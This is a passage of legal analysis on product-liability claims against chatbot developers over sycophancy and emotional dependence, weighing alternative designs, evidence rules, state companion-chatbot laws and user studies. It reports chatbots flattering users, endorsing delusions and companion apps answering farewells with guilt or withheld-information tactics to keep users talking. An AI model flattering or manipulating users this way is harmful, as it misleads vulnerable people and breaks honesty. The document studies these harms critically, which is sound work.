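The developer's best argument is that the early warnings were general and the injuries were rare. Researchers had warned about wrong answers, attachment and excessive trust, but had not established that flattery would cause psychosis or suicide. People had been talking to chatbots since the 1960s without an obvious surge in injuries. Among a hundred million users, some will become psychotic or suicidal each month whatever software they use, so the company couldn't conclude from a few terrible cases that its product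 was responsible. The Third Restatement doesn't require companies to guard against every conceivable danger.

Pre-release trials might not have helped either. If an injury affects one user in 100,000, a company would have to follow about 300,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case (the general rule is about 3/p users, where p is the chance of injury per user). Even if it saw a case, the company might not recognise that its product had caused the injury.

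A risk can be small for each user and still be one that a reasonable company would take seriously. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users six months before GPT-4o's release, so an injury to one in 100,000 would have harmed 1,000 people. The law on allergic reactions follows similar reasoning. A company must warn about an ingredient if a substantial number of people are allergic to it, and that number can be smaller if the reaction is more severe.

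The company could also have tested for the behaviour before anyone was injured. A tester can pretend to be a man who hears messages in his radio and count how often the chatbot agrees with him. If it agrees in 10% of conversations, the tester will almost certainly see the problem within a hundred attempts. What was already known in May 2024 was enough to see that encouraging such a man could be dangerous.

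The defence that a developer could not have foreseen the harm is stronger when the harm develops only over weeks of conversation, because a short test can miss it. But in August 2024 OpenAI identified long-term effects as something to investigate, so this defence is much weaker for the versions of GPT-4o it released after that.

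## Proving a reasonable alternative design

A plaintiff in Texas or New York must prove a better design to win a design claim, even after proving that the developer should have foreseen the harm. A careful plaintiff in California also offers this proof, because jurors there consider whether a safer design was feasible.

The plaintiff has to show that the alternative:

- was feasible when the developer deployed the version the plaintiff used
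- would have reduced the risk of this plaintiff's injury
- had an acceptable cost, including any new dangers
- would have left the product the same kind of product

Many sensible alternative designs fail because they wouldn't have helped the plaintiff. A reminder to take a break after three hours wouldn't help a man who talks to his chatbot for forty minutes a night. The Third Restatement's commentary also rejects an alternative that would have prevented the injury but introduced other dangers just as serious. A chatbot that refused to discuss sadness might avoid reinforcing one user's delusion but turn away many people who needed to talk.

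The rule that an alternative design must be the same kind of product could help companion-app companies. In *Adamo v. Brown & Williamson* (2008), a former smoker with lung cancer argued that cigarette makers should have used less tar and nicotine. New York's highest court rejected the claim because she hadn't shown that smokers would find such cigarettes as satisfying, and it considered satisfying smokers to be a cigarette's function. A companion-app company could similarly argue that a chatbot that never expresses love is a different product. The developer of a general assistant has a weaker argument, because people mostly want good answers from it, and it can give those without flattering them.

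### When an expert needs no prototype

Under the Third Restatement's commentary, the plaintiff doesn't have to build the alternative design. A qualified expert's testimony is enough if it reasonably supports the conclusion that the company could have adopted the design in practice at the time of sale. Sometimes the plaintiff doesn't need an expert, as in the commentary's example of a stuffed toy with hard buttons that a small child can pull off and choke on.

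Texas strictly requires an alternative design but doesn't require a prototype. In *General Motors v. Sanchez* (1999), the Supreme Court of Texas accepted an expert's proposal for a safer transmission and said the family suing didn't have to build and test one.

Judges screen expert testimony for reliability, and an untested design is easy to attack. This favours alternatives an expert can easily test, such as a different system prompt, over ones that are harder to test, such as a different training reward.

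Sometimes the developer has already built the alternative design. Anyone hurt by OpenAI's April 2025 update could cite the earlier version, which the company restored, as a working prototype.

### Changing the reward

Users' approval can favour agreeable replies, so the simplest change to training is to give approval less weight or remove it from the reward. Any developer that adds such a signal can remove it. But OpenAI has not published a measurement of the effect of its thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal alone, and it points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. An expert could propose keeping the thumbs-down and dropping the thumbs-up, but that would also need testing because users may give a thumbs-down to a reply that corrects them.

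A developer can instead keep the approval signal and subtract a penalty for agreement. If the penalty is λ, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by

exp((gap − λ)/β)

where the gap is how much higher the agreeing reply scores without the penalty, and β again sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that raters prefer the agreeing reply 55% of the time, which gives a gap of about 0.2.

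| Penalty λ | Chance of agreeing when the user is wrong (50% before training) | Chance of agreeing when the user is right (95% before training) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 12% | 72% |

The largest penalty nearly eliminates the flattery, but the model then fails to agree with more than a quarter of the users who are right. The developer therefore has to penalize only unwarranted agreement, so a person or another model must first judge whether the user is right, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for a quarrel between spouses.

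Papadatos and Freedman tested a version of this idea in 2024. They trained a simple detector to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity and subtracted its output from the reward, which made several open models less sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* later derived the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. Both papers came out after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, so a plaintiff who used the launch version would have to show that OpenAI could have worked out something similar earlier.

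### Training on better examples

Two other methods were public before GPT-4o's launch. In August 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google published *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. They generated examples in which a user gives an opinion on a claim that is true or false regardless of that opinion, then briefly fine-tuned models on the correct answers. The models then followed users' opinions less often, and their scores on standard knowledge tests changed little.

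In the second method, **consistency training**, the developer asks the model a question neutrally and records its answer, then asks again with a hint about what the user believes and trains the model to give the recorded answer. In March 2024, James Chua and colleagues reported that this reduced biased reasoning in GPT-3.5 Turbo by 86% for the kind of hint used in training, and by an average of 37% for other kinds. The method can't correct mistakes the model makes without the hint. A careless developer could also teach the model to ignore personal details that matter, such as a patient's allergy.

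Both experiments used short questions, most of which had right answers. They are good evidence that a developer could have reduced flattery about facts by May 2024, but weaker evidence that it could have stopped a chatbot from endorsing a delusion over several weeks.

The best evidence on delusions comes from OpenAI's update of 3 October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 clinicians helped to write model answers and rate replies. OpenAI defined good and bad behaviour in detailed guides and trained GPT-5 to follow them. It then estimated how much less often the model broke those guides:

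| Subject | Fall in undesired replies in live use, compared with the August version | Share of replies passing a deliberately hard test, August and October | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 27%, then 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77%, then 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 50%, then 97% | 42% |

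The August and October versions of GPT-5 are only seven weeks apart, so a developer can't attribute the whole improvement to a new generation of model. By 2025, companies had already been fine-tuning chatbots on expert-written answers for years, so an expert could reasonably testify that OpenAI could have done much of this work for GPT-4o.

The figures are limited as evidence because OpenAI wrote the guides, built the tests and graded most of the replies. The clinicians' ratings are more independent but show smaller improvements, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. The update also targeted emergencies, so a court can learn little from it about a case in which a chatbot praises a man for giving up his blood-pressure tablets.

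As for side effects, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists a slight fall in accuracy on short factual questions, from 46% to 44%, and a rise in made-up answers from 49% to 52%. HODL FM's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT’s mental health safeguards* reproduces a post in which Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI's restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". A developer would quote that post to show the drawbacks of the alternative design. A plaintiff would reply that OpenAI judged the restrictions worthwhile despite those drawbacks.

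### Steering internal traits

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, and their collaborators described **persona vectors**. They prompted a model to be sycophantic, prompted it to be the opposite, and averaged its internal activity in each case. The difference between the two averages is a direction, v, that corresponds to sycophancy. While the model writes, an engineer can replace its activity h with

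h − αv

where α sets the strength of the correction.

Subtracting the sycophancy vector reduced sycophancy in two small open models, but strong corrections also lowered their general knowledge scores. The researchers had better results when they added the vector during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. Because the vector already supplied the trait, fine-tuning built less of it into the parameters. This prevented much of the sycophancy with less damage to the models.

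A similar steering method for Meta's Llama 2 models, published in December 2023, was tested on several behaviours, including sycophancy. A plaintiff could cite it to show what was known in May 2024, though a laboratory demonstration doesn't prove that a company could safely run the method for a hundred million users.

### Tests that can block a launch

A developer can test each new version on simulated users and refuse to release one that endorses their false beliefs too often. These tests cost little compared with training. In April 2025, OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't part of its launch process, and the safety tests that could stop a launch mostly concerned malicious users. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials went well. In October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies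 to its standard tests.

A test is not an alternative design, because it changes nothing unless the company acts on the result. The plaintiff therefore has to identify what the company would have released if the new version had failed the test. Usually this is the version already in use, which is demonstrably feasible.

OpenAI's later releases show how this could work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August 2026 update, gives results from long conversations with simulated users who try to provoke bad replies. The figures are the share of the chatbot's replies that complied with OpenAI's policies:

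| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.4% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 96.5% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 81.6% | 83.9% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

OpenAI called the fall in the self-harm score from June to August statistically significant but still released the August version. It had seen no increase in bad replies during trials with real users. Someone injured while using the August version could propose the June version as the safer design. OpenAI would answer that the August version made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant and gave better health advice, and that going back to the older model would therefore have created other risks.

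### Do the improvements last in long conversations?

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) lists long conversations among the areas where the company's safeguards needed strengthening. Two months later, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations.

Improvement has been uneven since then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that in November the more conversational GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on mental health and emotional reliance than the October version, but better than the August one. These tests typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models.

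High percentages can also be misleading, because the August 2026 table counts replies rather than conversations. If each reply independently had a 96.1% chance of complying, all 50 replies in a conversation would comply only about 14% of the time (0.961⁵⁰). At 98.9%, they would all comply about 58% of the time. Bad replies probably cluster in particular conversations, which would leave more conversations without any, and the simulated users are much more provocative than most real ones. Even so, a difference of under three percentage points per reply can matter a great deal to someone who talks to a chatbot for hours.

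Experts should compare versions only within one table, because the same model can score differently in another. GPT-5.3 Instant scores 81.6% on self-harm in the August 2026 card but 92.4% in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published three months earlier. These tests also miss some flattery. The blogger thezvi observes in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's mental health measures record only whether the model violated policy, so a fawning reply that the policy allows counts as a success.

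Anthropic published less encouraging results in December 2025. Its newest models did well in simulated conversations that started afresh. But when Anthropic gave them real conversations in which an older Claude model had already gone wrong, Claude Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10% of the time and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, and found that it sometimes pushed back too much. A plaintiff whose conversation deteriorated gradually therefore can't rely on a model's score in fresh conversations.

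Anderson and colleagues add that single-session tests miss harm that builds up over many small nudges. They propose that developers offer a mode trained on delayed outcomes, such as whether users later regret a decision. This mode might address the problem directly, but such outcomes are slow to measure and hard to turn into a reward. Because the proposal dates from 2026, it is poor evidence of what a company could have built in 2024.

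### Limiting memory and persona

Memory can make a chatbot more sycophantic, and a developer can easily restrict that memory. ChatGPT's users have been able to turn memory off since OpenAI introduced it in 2024. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) suggests that courts limit how chatbots store, separate and use memories within and between conversations.

Removing a chatbot's memory would also stop it from recognising when a user's condition worsens across conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short temporary notes about earlier warning signs that the model uses only when there is a serious risk. In tests spanning separate conversations, the notes increased GPT-5.5 Instant's safe replies by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 52% in cases involving harm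 to others. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes. OpenAI doesn't report how often replies were safe without the notes, so a jury couldn't tell how safe they became. The notes don't yet cover delusions or emotional dependence. A plaintiff would do better to challenge memories that personalise the chatbot's opinions than to challenge memory in general.

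Limits on persona are most relevant to companion apps. In a 2025 study that Chapman and colleagues cite, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that popular companion apps responded to more than a third of 1,200 farewells with guilt or similar tactics. One app, Flourish, used none, which suggests that a companion can let its user leave. For the 15-year-old whose character begs her to stay, instructing the character to accept a goodbye would be a precise alternative that would leave its affection intact.

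### Break reminders and crisis conversations

OpenAI introduced break reminders in August 2025. A reminder requires only a timer, so any developer could have added one much earlier. But OpenAI's October account gives no separate figure for the reminders' effect, and a user can dismiss one with a tap. A firm limit on use would be harder to ignore. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* announced unlimited text chats for free users in August 2026, so the company knew how to limit them before then, though it may have limited them only to save computing power.

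Mondaq reports that plaintiffs also propose that a chatbot refuse outright to discuss self-harm methods. Refusal is feasible and narrow, but it doesn't help a user whose chatbot never discussed methods and only agreed that his life was hopeless. A chatbot could also end the conversation or hand it to a person. Another option is to send the conversation to a safer model, as OpenAI began doing in 2025.

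Ending a conversation may be dangerous for the user. When Anthropic let some Claude models end abusive conversations in August 2025, it told them not to do so if the user might be at imminent risk of self-harm. Real emergencies are also rare, which makes it hard to hand only those conversations to people. Suppose that 150 of every 100,000 users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, as OpenAI estimates, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. For every 100,000 users, it would flag about 1,130, of whom only 135, about one in eight, would be at risk. A developer could afford to show all of them a crisis line, but employing people to talk to them would cost much more and intrude on many users who were fine.

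### Age-based settings

Character.AI went furthest, ending open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025. OpenAI instead trains its models to behave differently with teenagers, for example by refusing romantic roleplay. Its first published tests of this training, in August 2026, had mixed results. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on eating disorders rose from 64% in the June version to 81%, but its score on emotional reliance went from 94% to 92%, a change that wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes building the protections for teenagers into the model's main post-training. GPT-6 Astra then did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories tested and was less likely to refuse harmless requests, so extra caution with dangerous requests doesn't have to make a chatbot worse at other tasks.

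These settings depend on knowing the user's age. If the company guesses, it will give some teenagers the adult version and treat some adults as children.

It also matters whether a protection is on by default. Chapman and colleagues found that most people keep the default settings and rarely turn on protections themselves. They recommend giving minors a chatbot without human-mimicking features by default. One of the organisations behind their work, Tech Justice Law, has a stake in the issue because it represents plaintiffs in chatbot cases, but the point about defaults is well supported. A plaintiff who proposes an optional safe mode would have to show that he would have turned it on.

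### Rival models as proof

A competing product can be the most persuasive alternative because its existence proves that it can be built. The Third Restatement's commentary allows a court to treat a product already on the market as a reasonable alternative if it does much the same job with less risk at a comparable cost.

In August 2025, Anthropic published results from an exercise in which it and OpenAI tested each other's models. Every model had some problems with sycophancy except o3, which OpenAI had released that April. A plaintiff could argue that OpenAI already had a less sycophantic model. OpenAI would say that o3 was a slower reasoning model, built for difficult problems rather than everyday conversation.

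SoftwareSeni's *Companionship AI Design Choices That Create Legal and Safety Risk* argues that Replika's layered safeguards, which restrict how a persona expresses emotion, prove that a safer companion was feasible when Character.AI was on the market. The safeguards show that a company could restrict a persona, but they don't prove that the result was safer, because users had described becoming dependent on Replika too. A rival's design helps a plaintiff only if it measurably reduces the danger that caused the injury, so the expert should test both products on the same messages.

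### When a jury can hear about a later fix

Most of the fixes with published results came after the injuries in the first lawsuits. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars evidence of a later safety measure if the plaintiff offers it to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule exists so that companies won't hesitate to make repairs. A court may still admit the evidence for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness or, if the company disputes it, proving that a precaution was feasible.

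A developer in federal court can therefore exclude evidence of the fix by conceding that it was feasible. But this concession helps the plaintiff, because feasibility is one of the things the plaintiff has to prove. The developer would then have to argue that its design was reasonable even though it could have adopted a safer one.

Rule 407 applies only to measures taken after the plaintiff's injury. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 came after Adam Raine's death but before Allan Brooks's crisis that May, so the rule wouldn't exclude it in a case like Brooks's. Federal courts also generally don't apply the rule to changes made by companies other than the defendant, so a plaintiff suing Google could point to OpenAI's rollback.

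California's rule is narrower, excluding later repairs only as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct", which a strict liability claim doesn't require. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man was injured when a Scout, an off-road vehicle, went into a canyon. He blamed its aluminium gearbox, which the manufacturer switched to malleable iron after the accident. The California Supreme Court let the jury hear about the change. It doubted that a mass producer would leave a product dangerous, and invite many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence out of one trial. That reasoning applies well to chatbot developers, which update their models every few months anyway.

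Whether jurors hear about the fix can therefore depend on the court. Most federal courts apply Rule 407 even when state law governs the claim, so it would apply in *Gavalas*. The plaintiffs in JCCP 5431 can use *Ault* for their strict liability claims. If they also claim negligence, the judge may have to tell jurors not to use the fix as proof of negligence.

Even if evidence of a fix made in October 2025 is admissible, it doesn't prove that the company could have made the fix in May 2024. An expert has to explain which parts of the fix depended on later research.

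### Companion-chatbot laws

Several states now require some of these safeguards. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

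New York has required a similar crisis protocol since November 2025, along with regular notices that the user isn't talking to a person. Washington's HB 2225 addresses attachment-fostering behaviour more directly. It prohibits "feigning distress" as a design pattern, according to SoftwareSeni. Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill for state legislators, would go further by imposing design duties for features likely to cause compulsive use or emotional dependence in minors.

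These laws help to show that the safeguards are feasible, particularly if the defendant now complies with them at little cost. They are less useful in claims about sycophancy. An early draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use, but legislators removed that provision. A developer could argue that the removal suggests the idea was impractical, though legislators drop provisions for many reasons.

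Complying with SB 243 isn't a defence to a product liability claim, because the act states that its duties add to those under other laws. Similarly, under the Third Restatement, breaking a safety statute makes a product defective with respect to the risks the statute addresses, while obeying it is only evidence that the design was reasonable. Florida law is more generous to manufacturers. It presumes that a product isn't defective if it met government standards that were meant to prevent the type of harm that occurred and were a condition of selling the product, although the plaintiff can rebut the presumption.

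Congress could change who has to prove a reasonable alternative design. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* reads the proposed AI LEAD Act as requiring developers to prove they adopted one, and warns that the bill could hold back beneficial uses of AI.

### Why "safer" is not specific enough

A plaintiff who asks only for a "safer" or "less engaging" chatbot has described a goal rather than a design. An expert can't test it, and jurors can't judge what it would have cost or whether people would still have wanted the product. "Less engaging" is especially weak because a developer could achieve it by making the chatbot slow or dull, which wouldn't have stopped it from endorsing a delusion.

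Chambers notes that the social media plaintiffs avoided this problem by challenging specific features. Chatbot plaintiffs also need to distinguish alternative designs from other reforms they might want. Chapman and colleagues recommend compliance officers and outside monitors. A court might order these after finding a company liable, but neither is an alternative chatbot design.

For the man who believes his employer is sending him messages through the radio, a usable proposal might be this:

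1. Start from the version of the model he used, and keep its other training the same.
2. Fine-tune it on several thousand conversations in which a user describes a false belief and the reply is kind but doesn't endorse it. Clinicians should write or check the replies, and some conversations should involve strange claims that are true, so that the model doesn't learn to doubt everyone.
3. Run the old and new versions through 1,000 simulated conversations of 100 messages each, and count how many include an endorsement of the delusion.
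4. Check both versions for accuracy, unnecessary refusals and users' ratings in ordinary conversations.

If the number of conversations with endorsements fell from 300 to 40 while the other scores barely moved, the expert would have strong evidence that the new version was feasible without sacrificing much performance. The developer's lawyer could still challenge that version if it also told users with real complaints about their employers that they were imagining things.

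## Weighing risk against utility

Suppose the plaintiff's expert has built the alternative, and it endorses the man's belief about radio messages in 40 simulated conversations instead of 300. The jury still has to decide whether the company should have released that version. It might cost more or please its users less, and the harm it makes less likely might already be very rare.

States list the factors differently. In *Voss*, New York's highest court told jurors to consider how useful the product is, how likely it is to injure someone, and whether the maker could have made it safer while keeping it useful and reasonably priced. Jurors should also consider whether the plaintiff knew of the danger and could have avoided it by taking care, and whether the maker can spread the cost of making the design safer. California's shorter list, based on *Barker*, leaves room for other relevant factors,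 which could include users' ability to protect themselves.

### Why the comparison is between two designs

A chatbot's benefits count in favour of its design only if a safer alternative would reduce them. Driving gets people to work, but that doesn't justify a badly placed fuel tank, because a car with a safer tank gets them to work too. Likewise, help with homework or a tax form can't justify flattery if a less flattering chatbot would give the same help. If the jury instead weighed a few tragedies against everything people use the chatbot for, as a developer would like, hardly any popular product could have a defective design. Similarly, a plaintiff can count an injury against the design only if the alternative would have made it less likely.

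The alternative is therefore better if

harm prevented > extra cost + benefits lost

Knox and colleagues treat a companion chatbot as harmful if it leaves someone worse off than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. Most design claims depend on the second comparison. A trial comparing users of two versions of a chatbot is therefore much closer to what the jury has to decide than one comparing chatbot users with people who play word games, which measures the value of having a chatbot at all.

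### How many users are at risk

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates give a rough idea of how many ChatGPT users are vulnerable. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that the last group was about 1.2 million people. Signs of emotional attachment appeared in only 0.03% of messages.

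The same person can fall into more than one of these groups, so a lawyer shouldn't add the percentages. OpenAI also warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that its detectors sometimes flag the wrong people. False alarms matter a lot when a condition is rare. If only 0.1% of users were truly attached and the detector caught nine in ten of them, a false-alarm rate of 0.06% would produce the published 0.15%.

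Federal surveys find that about one American adult in twenty seriously considers suicide in a given year, so many vulnerable users would probably be unwell whatever software they used. A plaintiff needs to know how many of these users would have been better off with a different chatbot.

### What heavy use does and doesn't prove

Emotional use is concentrated in a small group. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran automated detectors over more than 3 million conversations, looking for cues such as pet names and requests for emotional support. They looked closely at about 6,000 unusually heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of these users rarely or never triggered most of the detectors, but a few did so in more than half of their conversations.

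The team also surveyed 4,076 users. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to have more emotional conversations with it. But people chose whether to answer the survey, and Phang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether the model's behaviour or events in users' lives explained the patterns. Someone going through a divorce, for example, may talk to a chatbot more because of it.

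The same two organisations ran a four-week trial to study cause and effect more directly. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked, which made nine groups of about 109 people. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

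People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier, saw less of other people, and had higher scores for dependence and problematic use. This is only a correlation, even though the trial was randomized, because nobody randomly assigned how long people talked. Lonely people may have talked for longer.

Which chatbot people were assigned made less difference. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that both voices did better than text on loneliness and dependence, after adjusting for time spent. That adjustment is a weakness, because the assigned chatbot affected how long people used it. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. In a later version, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

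A developer can fairly cite that result, but it doesn't prove that a chatbot's design is harmless. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, far less than the 300 hours in three weeks that Allan Brooks alleges. Of the 2,539 people recruited, only 981 finished, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so the slight overall fall in loneliness could have come from the season or the holidays.

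### Experiments that changed the design

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested attachment more directly. They adjusted the internal activity of one of Meta's Llama models to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, and participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

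On 100-point scales, people who used a relationship-seeking version of the chatbot felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and were about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future, than people who used a relationship-avoiding one. Their emotional and social health was no better or worse. Letting the model remember earlier conversations mostly made little difference, which does not help a plaintiff who argues that memory caused his attachment.

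The researchers also counted people who wanted the chatbot more as the weeks passed while liking it less, a pattern they treat as a sign of dependence. They estimated that the relationship-seeking versions produced one extra case for every 23 people. When they compared personal conversations with a relationship-seeking version to political ones with a relationship-avoiding version, they estimated one extra case for every 11 people.

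This is causal evidence that a design choice can foster attachment, but it doesn't mean that one user in 23 is injured. Across the whole trial, 23% of participants fitted the pattern, about 150 times the share of ChatGPT users in OpenAI's attachment estimate, so the pattern must be much milder than what OpenAI counted. A developer can also object that the relationship-avoiding versions were colder than the model normally is, and that nobody would sell them.

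The best evidence on sycophancy comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it every other day for three weeks. The neutral chatbot presented several points of view without taking the user's side, which makes it a fairer alternative to the sycophantic one than the fault-finding chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

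Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. They spent just as much time with other people. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and Ibrahim and colleagues think this narrow gap explains part of the fall in satisfaction.

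A fall of 0.19 points isn't an injury anyone could sue over, but it helps a plaintiff show that the flattery left ordinary users measurably worse off, with no lasting benefit that the researchers could find. A jury can learn little about psychosis or suicide from either trial, because both were far too small to detect such rare injuries. Evidence on the gravest harms therefore has to come from company records and individual cases, and it will be weaker evidence of causation.

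### What users get from a warm chatbot

People value chatbots for emotional support partly because other support is hard to get. Vecchione and colleagues cite an average wait of 48 days for behavioural health care in the United States, and a survey in which 60% of therapists were not taking new patients. One of their participants couldn't afford $200 for therapy, while a chatbot subscription costs about $20 a month. Other participants valued being able to talk at any hour without feeling judged.

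Some users report much larger benefits. Chu and colleagues cite a survey by Maples and colleagues in which 3% of Replika users credited the app with relieving suicidal thoughts. Users' accounts can't establish that the app did this, just as a family's account can't establish that a chatbot caused a death, but a jury that takes reports of harm seriously should take these reports seriously too.

The trials are less encouraging about loneliness. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers asked 296 first-semester university students to either text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. But many lonely people don't have another student they can text late at night.

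In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 adults either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. A later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), adds that four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, a result that helps companion-app companies.

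Most of the support that Vecchione's participants described would remain if the chatbot were redesigned. A chatbot can answer at midnight, cost $20 a month and listen kindly without telling users they are right about everything. The redesign would remove only whatever benefit flattery or simulated affection adds.

Users do seem to get something from both relationship-seeking and sycophantic chatbots. In the British trial, people found the relationship-seeking versions about 7 points more engaging on average, though no more helpful. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to praise its objectivity.

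The strongest sign that people value a chatbot's particular manner came in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some as though they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Most users had no paid account and couldn't select it, so that figure understates its following.

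A developer can cite the protests as proof that a less warm chatbot deprives people of something they care about, and a plaintiff can cite them as proof of dependence. The protests are better evidence of what people want than of what benefits them, since people in the British trial wanted more of the relationship-seeking chatbot even as they enjoyed it less. Some of GPT-4o's admirers also missed its writing style, which a less sycophantic model could keep.

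### Does engagement count as a benefit?

The risk-utility test concerns a product's usefulness to its users and the public. A chatbot that keeps people talking may earn its developer more from subscriptions or advertisements, but under the Third Restatement's commentary, the effect of liability on corporate earnings is not a factor. A developer therefore can't defend a feature by showing that removing it would cut revenue.

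Companion apps sometimes reply manipulatively when users say goodbye, and these replies may do little except keep people in the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured how often this happens by having GPT-4o play a user who chats briefly and then says goodbye. Across five popular apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz.

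In a later experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages on average. If the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. The other four manipulative replies also kept people longer than the ordinary farewell.

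Curiosity explained the extra engagement when the chatbot held something back, and anger explained some of the extra messages, but enjoyment did not explain the effect. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave. In another experiment, they found that such tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app.

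An extra minute spent trying to leave does not benefit the user, so a design that eliminates it loses no utility. In other cases, engagement can be evidence of usefulness. Someone who spends an hour improving a job application with a chatbot probably stays because it helps. The court has to ask why people stayed and whether they would miss the feature if it were removed.

Revenue can matter indirectly. If a company could pay for the safer design only by raising its price or ending its free version, users would lose something, and jurors could count that loss. The company would have to show that the safer design would force one of these changes.

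### Can users protect themselves?

Just as a lathe operator can see the blade and keep his hands away from it, a ChatGPT user can close the app, turn off its memory or ask it for blunt criticism. These options help the developer most when the claimant is a healthy adult who knew that the chatbot flattered him and asked for more.

Knowing about a chatbot's risks is a weaker safeguard when the product affects the judgment a person needs to protect himself. A man who believes his chatbot has confirmed a conspiracy against him has no obvious reason to ask for a second opinion. Knowledge also protects people less when avoiding the danger means giving up the only support available. Vecchione's participants often recognised the risks but carried on because they had nowhere else to go.

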